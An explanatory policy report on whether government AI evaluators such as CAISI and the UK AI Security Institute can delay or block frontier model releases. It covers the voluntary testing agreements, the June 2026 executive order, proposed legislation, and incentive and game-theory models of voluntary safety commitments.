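# Can a government evaluator stop the release of an AI model? The force of voluntary testing agreements

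## Who tests AI models before release, and what a test can lead to

The companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, let government institutes test these models before public release. The main tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in the United Kingdom it is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The companies do this voluntarily under testing agreements, which are memoranda of understanding or similar documents.

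A recommendation against release is advice from one of these institutes that a company not release a model, or not yet, or not in its present form. For example, an institute might test a model due to launch in three weeks, find that it gives real help to someone breaking into computer networks, and advise the company against releasing it.

Neither institute can make the company follow its advice. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is "legally obliged to listen" to CAISI. The launch may still be delayed, but that decision belongs to the company, which may have its own reasons to wait, or to other offices with powers the institute lacks.

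### The two institutes

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after the president's 2023 executive order on AI, to develop tests and guidelines for advanced systems. NIST is the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards, and it does not regulate industry. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI became the first companies to sign memoranda with the institute. According to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after release and give feedback on possible safety improvements.

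Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the word "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes him promising that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", though he kept national security in the mission. The testing seems to have changed less than the rhetoric. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements, and Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated theirs. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the renamed center's core function as largely unchanged and says all five major American labs are taking part, but it doesn't include Meta among the five.

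By early November 2026 the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change was probably due to a late September executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Nearly everything on record happened under the older names, and CAISI remains the most convenient of the three.

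NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the center's current mandate. The center is to be industry's main contact in the government for testing, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also assesses foreign systems, helps to develop voluntary standards, and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. The page does not list a power to approve, delay or refuse a release.

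The center is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer includes a government loan and puts the center's budget at about $15 million, with UK AISI's almost six times as large. Both comparisons put UK AISI's budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million. The center's leadership also changed repeatedly in 2026. The White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the center's acting director. Two former officials told the AP that the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

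Reshuffles like these would be harder if the center were established by law, but Congress had apparently not done that by December 2026. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would do so. The House Science Committee advanced it unanimously in June, and FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts the proposed funding at $20 million a year. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor, though Obernolte thought a combined vote in December was possible. On 24 November, the Russian business daily Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation, including its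 provision establishing CAISI, before the new Congress sits on 3 January 2027.

Passing H.R. 9363 would do little for the institute in the three-week case. According to Transformer's analysis, the bill would let CAISI continue its current work with more stability and slightly more money. The bill also calls for a study of whether the center should have additional authorities, which tends to confirm that the bill does not grant them.

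The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, so that the state could examine advanced models itself. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasize crime and national security.

UK AISI is not a regulator either, but Transformer thinks it has more influence than CAISI, its American counterpart. It feeds into the work of regulators and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer cites the system cards (technical documents that companies publish about a new model) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found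 by CAISI. This is decent evidence that UK AISI finds vulnerabilities and that companies take note, but poor evidence on whether it could delay a release, since all of these models were released. Companies also choose what to put in their system cards, so CAISI's absence may be partly due to secrecy.

### From access to launch

A pre-deployment evaluation is any testing of a model before its public release. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, outlines American practice.

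The company first gives the institute access to the model, often in a different version from the one customers will get. A commercial model comes with safeguards, which are measures meant to keep it from giving dangerous help. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and adds classifiers, separate programs that screen exchanges with the model and block what looks dangerous. Developers frequently give CAISI models with these safeguards reduced or removed, because a tester who wants to know whether a model can help design a pathogen learns little from a refusal. A refusal shows that the safeguard worked that time, but not what the model could do without it. Testers need to know this because safeguards do fail. Anyone who finds a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, can use at least part of the capability that the safeguards were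 blocking.

Testers need to measure both what a model can do with its safeguards off and how hard those safeguards are to get past. A model with dangerous capabilities may still be fit for release if its safeguards are strong. A recommendation against release makes the most sense when a model has a dangerous capability and the testers got past its safeguards.

NIST names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main areas of testing. Testers from other agencies may join through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, presumably because some questions about weapons cannot be included in an unclassified test. NIST lists a joint pre-deployment evaluation by the American and British institutes among its past work.

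The executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release. These are models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by the government. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the order assigns the classified benchmarking to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CAISI does not lead in setting the threshold.

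After testing, the institute reports to the company. In 2024 NIST described this as feedback on "potential safety improvements", and in 2026 it wrote of "driving voluntary product improvements". Both phrases suggest that the company receives a list of things to fix. Neither announcement mentions a pass mark or a final opinion on whether the company should release the model.

The company then decides what to do. It can retrain the model, tighten a classifier and ask the institute to test again, release the model to only a few customers, postpone the launch, or launch as planned. Its safety framework, the published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, may commit it to one of these steps. With three weeks left before launch, there may not be time for both a repair and a second round of tests, in which case the company has to either delay the launch or skip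 the retest. The agreements also provide for the institute to assess the model after release.

### Access, findings, advice, requests and orders

Talk of the government "vetting" a model can mean any of five acts, and they need very different kinds of authority.

| Act | Can the evaluator do it alone? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Having access to the model | No | The company's consent |
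| Reporting a finding | To the company, yes; to the public, not reliably | For publication, the consent of its superiors |
| Recommending against release | Yes | Nothing, but nobody has to follow the advice |
| Asking for a delay | Yes | The company's agreement |
| Ordering a delay or a stop | No | An authority with a legal power to give the order |

The evaluator's main weakness is that it depends on companies for access. Under any voluntary arrangement, it can test a company's next model only if the company agrees, so it has a reason to give less unwelcome advice about the current one. It is not publicly known whether this has ever softened a report.

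An evaluator can probably always report its findings in private, but it cannot always publish them. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and ABC News reports that members of Congress began asking why in August. The stop may not have covered foreign models, since NIST still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. But a finding that an American company dislikes about its own model may now reach only that company and a few officials.

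A recommendation adds a judgment to a finding. For example, an evaluator might find that a model completes a certain network attack in three tries out of ten. Advising the company to hold the model back until its classifiers detect the attack would be a recommendation, because it requires a view on how much risk is too much. CAISI's published mandate neither calls for such a view nor forbids it.

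A request to delay a release has no more legal force than a recommendation to delay it, but it matters who asks. Lau and colleagues report that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A company that receives such a request from the White House has to consider what the White House might do next, whereas CAISI has nothing further to threaten. Unlike a request, a standstill, which is a fixed period during which a company may not release a model while it deals with a finding, would require a contract or a law.

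A government needs legal power to order a company to restrict a model. The clearest American example of such an order also comes from June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive barred Anthropic from giving foreign persons access to the models without permission, which led the company to withdraw both from the public. CAISI belongs to the same department, and its staff seem to have tested the model days earlier. But Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, and instead describes a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

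The June executive order did not give the evaluator the power to stop a model. It expressly authorizes no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The main bills pending in Congress would not give the evaluator that power either. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a deployment that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a rival bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Under either bill, CAISI would still have to persuade a cabinet department to hold a launch.

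A first look at the record from 2024 to 2026 turned up no public case in which CAISI or UK AISI recommended against a release, though a thorough search might find one. This is only weak evidence that no such case exists, because the advice would reach the company in private, the company would have little reason to publicize it, and CAISI has stopped publishing its reports. NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models "that remain unreleased". NIST gives no reason why those models were still unreleased, and some may simply have been waiting for their launch dates, so the statement does not show that CAISI opposed their release.

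## Three views on how much an evaluator's advice should count

CAISI and UK AISI can only advise, and people who follow AI policy disagree about how much that matters. Some think advice without a law behind it will fail when it matters most. Others think companies already have strong reasons to listen, whatever the agreements say. A third group thinks no testing institute should be able to stop a release, whether by law or by pressure.

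For the model due to launch in three weeks, supporters of a statute want a public authority that can delay the launch if the company refuses to wait. People who trust in leverage expect the company to wait without an order. Opponents of a veto want the company to read the advice and decide for itself.

### Advice needs a law behind it

Supporters of a statute argue that a company is less willing to follow advice when it has more to lose by doing so. It can easily agree to a repair that takes an afternoon, but is more likely to resist when the model is its best product and a rival is about to launch. The most capable models tend to be both the most dangerous and the most profitable, so companies will probably take advice on small matters and resist it on large ones.

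In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) judges the White House accord of 29 September 2026 by the standard for CFIUS agreements. CFIUS can require companies to reduce national security risks from foreign investments, and by law its agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord is a one-page commitment signed by President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies, who "believe" each company "should" have four layers of controls and audits. A government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The firmer word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI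 pact is not enough*, adds that the accord leaves the companies free to define their own oversight. But the accord is about internal controls and outside auditors, so these criticisms apply to the government testing agreements only if their wording is equally loose.

One of the most detailed proposals for a statute comes from Anthropic, a company that the statute would bind. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation". In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and an early law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei changed his position after concluding from Claude Mythos Preview,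 an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, that the risks had arrived.

He wants a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, which tests and certifies aircraft. Any model above a threshold of computing power would have to be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then "block or deter" a release that presented unacceptable risks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the penalties in the company's accompanying framework are civil fines that are tied to global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations.

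Even this proposal would not necessarily give an evaluator a veto. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects, and the government would consider their assessment before deciding. In the three-week case, the institute might still only advise, but its advice would go to a government with the power to act on it.

Anthropic had another reason to want a law after the June export control order. The company complained that neither industry nor government had an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak is. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic asks for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". Such a law would protect companies as well as the public, because setting out when the government may stop a release also limits when it may do so.

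Brad Carson, who heads Public First, a bipartisan super PAC that campaigns for AI safety, made much the same point to CNN. In *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, Gold quotes him calling the government's approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". But Carson thinks the government may recall a dangerous AI model as it would any other dangerous product, provided it acts transparently and fairly.

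Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposal would bring new accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance, or that it uses frightening scenarios as marketing. A large company can afford compliance more easily than a small one. But the compute threshold would exempt most small companies, and Anthropic's own models would be among the first that the government could block. I take the suspicion seriously, but I think it justifies reading the proposal's details more than it justifies rejecting the argument.

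Timing is a harder problem for supporters of a statute. Amodei himself writes that Congress can take several years to act and that the first government measures are at least a year behind the technology.

OpenAI also wants a mandatory system, but one that leaves the final decision to the company. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and he asked Congress to pass national rules before it adjourned. OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), proposes a law that would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has enough expertise and staff. CAISI would recommend fixes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The company would have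 to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the company could launch without penalty.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's, under which the government can block or reverse a deployment. It also warns that policymakers would still have to build much of what OpenAI's system needs to work. In the three-week case, OpenAI's plan would let the company launch on schedule, but its customers and rivals could read what CAISI had found and why the company had gone ahead. The law would require the test and the disclosure, but any pressure to hold back the model would have to come from the publicity. Lehane may go further in his September post, where he asks governments for shared "safety bars" that determine when development should slow or stop, since somebody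 would presumably need the power to enforce them.

### Voluntary agreements already have force

OpenAI's blueprint assumes that a company may follow advice it is free to ignore, because ignoring it would hurt the company. Defenders of voluntary agreements think this is already true. Some argue for such agreements openly, while others only rely on the pressure behind them.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, has called for voluntary commitments while other members of Congress push for mandatory safeguards, according to *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), an article in the progressive outlet Common Dreams. The article quotes Trump calling the September accord "morally binding" and Senator Elizabeth Warren calling self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Scott Kupor is vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force Trump announced in October. In MeriTalk's *White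 House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He points to existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws as part of the framework.

Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official who also sits on the task force, was blunter. He promised to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

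One source of pressure on a company is its reputation. A company that launched against advice and then suffered a serious incident would struggle to explain itself to customers and investors. Lehane writes that technical leadership will matter little if people do not trust the technology enough to adopt it. But reputation only helps if people learn of the advice. In *Cato’s Londoño* (2026), Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to reported plans for an invitation-only testing framework with unpublished results. Under such a framework, a company could ignore CAISI's advice without any customer knowing.

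Government contracts are another source of pressure. In February 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to provide a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Grossi (2026), in *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight*, thinks this taught every organization that depends on a federal contract, grant or approval to avoid public stands that the administration dislikes. She considers such pressure unconstitutional, but its defenders could use the same explanation of why it works. The threat loses force once the government has carried it out, since the Pentagon can hardly threaten to withdraw work that Anthropic no longer has. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that in October Michael ruled out Anthropic's return to Pentagon work.

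Companies also have to deal with the same officials again. When Anthropic got its models back, it promised the government expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work toward a shared voluntary standard for the industry. At the time, it was still coordinating with the government over which other organizations could use Mythos 5. A company in that position has good reason to take official advice about its next model seriously.

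Finally, a government can threaten regulation or direct sanctions. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) describes the American arrangement as a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

### When a company would wait

A simple inequality captures how these pressures work together. A company waits if:

D < p × F + V

D is the cost of the delay to the company. F is the penalty for launching against the advice, and p is the chance that the company will suffer it. V is the value of continued cooperation with the government, including contracts and goodwill when the next model is due.

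Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month's delay would cost a company $200 million. The company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the government will punish a launch with an export control order, which would cost it $1.5 billion. It values continued cooperation at $80 million. The expected penalty is $150 million, so the expected cost of launching is $230 million. That is more than the cost of the delay, so the company waits. If the chance of a penalty were below 8 percent, it would launch.

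Small changes to the example can reverse the decision. All figures in the table are invented and in millions of dollars.

| What changes | Cost of delay | Expected penalty plus value of cooperation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 150 + 80 = 230 | Wait |
| Few officials know of the advice, so the chance of a penalty falls to 1 percent | 200 | 15 + 80 = 95 | Launch |
| A rival is about to launch, so the delay costs more | 350 | 150 + 80 = 230 | Launch |
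| The company has already lost most of its government work | 200 | 150 + 20 = 170 | Launch |

The evaluator has little control over any of these quantities. It cannot impose the penalty, and other agencies hold most of the contracts. Its best chance of influencing the company is to tell more powerful officials what it found, which makes a penalty more likely. Who hears the advice may therefore matter more than how strongly the evaluator words it.

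However, the chance of a penalty gives a company a reason to wait only if waiting makes the penalty less likely, so a government that punishes unpredictably weakens its own leverage. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that it had worked with officials to test its model and had been assured that the model was safe, before the Commerce Department imposed export controls anyway. Suppose that the company in the example would face a 4 percent chance of a penalty even if it followed all the advice. Ignoring the advice would then add only 6 percentage points to that chance, an expected cost of $90 million. Adding the $80 million for cooperation brings the total to $170 million, so the company launches.

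The inequality also leaves out the company's opinion of the finding. If its engineers agree that the model is dangerous, they will expect an early launch to bring lawsuits or a damaging attack, and waiting will look much more attractive. Leverage therefore matters most when the company thinks the evaluator is wrong.

OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June fits the inequality fairly well. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* quotes the company's explanation that this was the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". OpenAI apparently judged that a short delay would hurt it less than a dispute. But the request came from the White House, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. The episode is therefore evidence that companies listen to the White House after a show of force, but much weaker evidence about whether they would listen to CAISI.

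### A game-theory model of voluntary promises

The inequality describes one company at a time, but companies also respond to each other. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modeled a race between two development teams. Their results give some support to voluntary agreements.

The teams work through an average of W rounds toward a large prize, B. In each round, a team works either safely, at a cost of c and a speed of 1, or unsafely, at no cost and a faster speed, s. The teams also divide a small income, b, each round according to their speeds. The first team to finish takes the prize, and teams that finish together share it. A team that works unsafely has a probability r of losing all its gains in a disaster.

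Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000, 100 rounds, an income of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and an unsafe speed of 1.5 in one set of calculations. If the risk of disaster is 50 percent, their formulas give a team these average payoffs per round:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Team works safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Team works unsafely | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Each team would get 51 if both worked safely and 38.5 if both worked unsafely. But a team gets more by working unsafely, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without outside pressure both teams will probably cut corners.

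What is better for the pair conflicts with what teams tend to choose only at intermediate levels of risk. The prize is so large that the other payoffs hardly matter. Two unsafe teams win it s times as fast as two safe ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − r. Safety is therefore better for the pair when s(1 − r) is less than 1, that is, when r is above 1 − 1/s. If r is also above 1 − 1/(3s), teams tend to choose safety on their own. When s is 1.5, the conflict lies between risks of about 33 and 78 percent.

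Punishing all unsafe work helps in this range, but it does harm at lower risk because it discourages gambles that benefit both teams. To punish only the right cases, a regulator would need to know the risk and the speed in advance, and it usually doesn't know them when a technology is new.

Han and colleagues therefore let teams promise to work safely before the race begins. The promise takes effect only if both teams agree, and making it slightly reduces a team's payoff. A team that breaks its promise loses speed. This penalty is imposed either by an outside institution or by the other team, which slows itself down too by doing so. Teams that refuse to promise can take risks without punishment.

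Han and colleagues compare five strategies. A team can promise to work safely and keep its word, with or without punishing a partner who cheats. It can promise and cheat. It can also refuse to promise and then work either safely or unsafely. Teams that intend to keep their word work unsafely if the other side refuses to promise. The punishing strategy is available only when teams do the punishing themselves. Teams tend to copy more successful teams and occasionally try something new. The researchers calculate how often each strategy prevails in the long run.

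They find that voluntary promises with penalties lead to socially beneficial outcomes in all the short races they consider. Where the teams' private interests conflict with their common interest, promises produce more safety than punishment alone. Promises also leave teams free to take worthwhile risks.

This result supports voluntary agreements that penalize broken promises, but not all voluntary agreements. A company that promises only to let CAISI test a model can release it against CAISI's advice without breaking that promise. The result also does not support Michael's threat against companies that do not cooperate, because the threat could apply to companies that never promised anything. It is closer to the blanket punishment that Han and colleagues warn about.

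The model also leaves out much of what makes real release decisions difficult. A disaster wipes out the careless team's gains, but the payoffs don't include harm to the public. If an AI model helped someone shut down a hospital's network, the damage to patients would not count. The model therefore probably makes too many risks look worth taking. It also assumes that teams with an agreement can easily identify a cheat, whereas an evaluator has to judge danger from imperfect tests. Unlike real companies, the two teams have the same costs and choice of speeds. The model also leaves out the possibility of a team being punished for political reasons, which is one of the main fears of people who oppose a veto.

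### No evaluator should be able to stop a release

Londoño argues that the June interventions turned a nominally voluntary process into "a licensing system in disguise". He predicts that any agency with the power to approve models will punish companies that the administration dislikes. He thinks informal licensing is even worse than formal licensing. The Food and Drug Administration, whose approval process he also considers deeply flawed, at least has to decide on technical grounds and follow due process. Anthropic, by contrast, had no public standard to meet and no published expert report to dispute, and had to negotiate privately to get its models back.

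Noble and McSherry (2026) share some of this concern. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, they call the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had a narrower objection. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". He had told staff, in a memo that Gold describes, that the government was approving access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer". His objection is compatible with delaying some releases, but it shows how a power to delay can become a power to decide which businesses get a valuable tool first. Those businesses would then have a strong reason to lobby for early access.

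Large AI companies might also capture the process, shaping it to suit themselves. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an unsigned article in Andrew Ng's newsletter, raises this danger and questions whether governments should intervene, because only a few models might get through. If they intervene anyway, the article calls for a process that is "fair, stable, transparent, and reasonably permissive". Ng, an AI researcher, has an interest in the matter. The article discloses that he serves on the board of Amazon, whose researchers' work on Fable 5 led to the June order. The concern about capture is still reasonable, and Han and colleagues likewise note that heavy regulation makes it harder for small start-ups to compete.

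To show the danger of delay, opponents of a veto can cite Amodei's complaint that new drugs typically take seven or eight years to pass through the American and European regulatory systems, partly because regulators assume that most drugs will fail. He wants to speed up drug approval while creating a new regulatory process for AI. Opponents can fairly ask why an AI regulator would not become equally slow. OpenAI's proposed deadline is one answer, but if an institute as small as CAISI ran out of time, a dangerous model could launch by default.

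Competition with China is another common objection. In MeriTalk's report, Kupor says that slowing down would not stop America's adversaries from advancing the technology. This is a stronger argument against halting development than against delaying a release. During a three-week hold, a company can keep improving the model and using it internally, so the delay hurts its sales more than its technical progress. But a longer or less predictable restriction could do lasting damage. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* points out that countries that see Washington limit access to the best models have a strong incentive to develop their own or turn to less restrictive partners.

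The free expression argument is that people use AI models to write, make images and find information, and a government that can hold back a model could do so because it dislikes the model's output or what its developer says. Londoño (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. Grossi wants courts to require clear authorization from Congress before officials use a discretionary power in a way that burdens speech. Where there are signs of retaliation, she would make the government prove that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. A power limited to cyberattacks and weapons would leave less room for abuse than a general power over unsafe models, although officials could still use it as a pretext.

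Most of these objections apply more strongly to secret or arbitrary decisions than to a narrow law with published standards and a right of appeal. Londoño seems to partly accept this, since he asks Congress for a "statutorily bound regime" that covers only significant risks and subjects regulators to oversight. He also has some sympathy for voluntary arrangements. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) describes the September accord as a positive step in many ways but warns that it leaves other questions unanswered.

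Other parties also combine the views. Anthropic offers voluntary cooperation while it asks for a binding law. OpenAI wants Congress to make testing mandatory but doesn't want CAISI to have a veto. Kupor opposes a broad slowdown, yet he says the government won't simply wait for companies to report that they have done their work. Much of the disagreement is therefore about particular powers and safeguards, and it comes down to five questions:

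- **What do the documents say?** If a company has promised to delay a release on an evaluator's advice, then launching anyway breaks a promise. If it has promised only access, the advice depends on goodwill and outside pressure.
- **What does the law add?** Kupor thinks that existing laws can help to hold developers accountable. Supporters of a new statute doubt that this is enough, and opponents of a veto want to know what limits the government's own power.
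- **What do governments do under pressure?** Leverage works best when penalties predictably follow defiance. If officials punish companies that cooperate, or spare the ones they like, companies have less reason to follow advice.
- **Do companies keep promises that cost them something?** The inequality predicts that they will wait when waiting is cheap. The important cases are those in which a company gave up substantial revenue or let a rival get ahead.
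- **Can tests justify a stop?** Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities that prompted the order against Fable 5. If evaluators cannot reliably tell when a model adds a serious new danger, even a well-written law could stop the wrong releases.

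## What the US agreements and the executive order say

No publicly available American document requires a company to hold back a model on an evaluator's advice. Companies apparently promise access in the testing agreements and promise audits in the White House accord of September, while the executive order of June 2026 only invites them to take part. In each case, the company decides what to do about a bad result.

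The White House published the executive order in full, and President Trump posted the accord online. But outsiders know about the testing agreements mainly from two NIST press releases, and about the August framework from people who were briefed on it.

### The testing agreements of 2024 and 2026

Under the 2024 memoranda, OpenAI and Anthropic give the institute access to "major new models" and get feedback in return. NIST's announcement of 29 August 2024 also mentions joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and close collaboration with the British institute on the feedback. The announcement does not address findings serious enough to delay a model's release.

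Even the promise of access is vague. NIST does not define a major model, explain who decides whether a new model is one, or specify how many days before release the company will provide access. If the memoranda are equally vague, the company with a launch in three weeks could hand over its model two days before the launch and still keep its promise.

NIST says the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are also meant to keep the government informed about AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition". CAISI can do this without ever advising against a release.

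NIST says the renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but it did not list the changes. Differences between the 2024 and 2026 announcements may reflect some of them. The 2024 announcement repeatedly mentions safety and also refers to the British institute and President Biden's executive order. The 2026 announcement mentions none of these and adds classified testing and evaluators from other agencies. A new administration was able to reopen the agreements, and the companies went along. A clause requiring a company to wait before releasing a model could presumably be removed the same way.

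Both announcements summarize the agreements without reproducing them. The full text could come out through a Freedom of Information Act request, although the act exempts confidential commercial information, or through a lawsuit between the government and one of the companies. The lack of a waiting period in a press release is weak evidence that the agreement has none, because press releases are short and a company that had agreed to wait might not want its customers to know.

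There is somewhat better evidence that the agreements contain no such duty. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as "voluntary", which would be an odd word if the companies had signed a promise to make them. Transformer also found that nobody is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. OpenAI, which has negotiated with the institute twice, has proposed a legal duty to publish and answer CAISI's findings. It would have had less reason to do so if its own agreement already contained one, though it may have wanted its rivals to face the same rule. The companies have probably promised only access and cooperation. Anthropic made some additional promises to the government in June, but the known ones are also about access, notice and joint work.

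### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The third section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, covers frontier models. In it, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and to design a voluntary framework with developers.

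The director of the NSA decides whether a model passes the threshold for a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department. The agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, when they design the process, but the NSA director does not have to consult the Commerce Department about individual models. The order does not mention CAISI, the main American tester, so CAISI has no guaranteed part in the order's central decision.

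The threshold is also based only on hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into networks would not be a covered frontier model, even though biosecurity is one of CAISI's main areas of testing.

Once the NSA has designated a model, its developer may give the government early access and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model before everyone else. The designation is not a judgment that the model is unfit for release. In the same order, Trump tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate, and to set up a clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities and distributes patches. The plan is to let defenders use these models to find and fix holes in widely used software before attackers get the same tools.

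This head start is sensible for a model that finds software flaws, because a patch can remove a flaw for good. It works less well when there is no patch or when patching takes longer than the head start. The order has no procedure for extending the access period in either case, or for what happens if a tester concludes that the model should not be released. Officials are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the government need not tell the company everything it found, and the company need not reply.

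### What the 30 days come before

Developers may give the government access to their models for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first trusted partner, followed by the hospitals, banks and security companies, and then the public. Many summaries, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release.

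Lawyers have also had some trouble with which release the order refers to. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, opens by describing a review before public release, but its list of provisions correctly refers to trusted partners. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) read the order to mean that the access period would be followed by a narrow release to trusted partners rather than an immediate broad one.

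The difference can add weeks to the government's access before the public launch. Suppose a company plans to release its model to selected banks and hospitals on 15 October and to the public on 1 November. The government's access could begin on 15 September, 47 days before the public launch. If the company instead launches to everyone on 15 October, the government gets 30 days at most. The order sets no minimum gap between the two releases.

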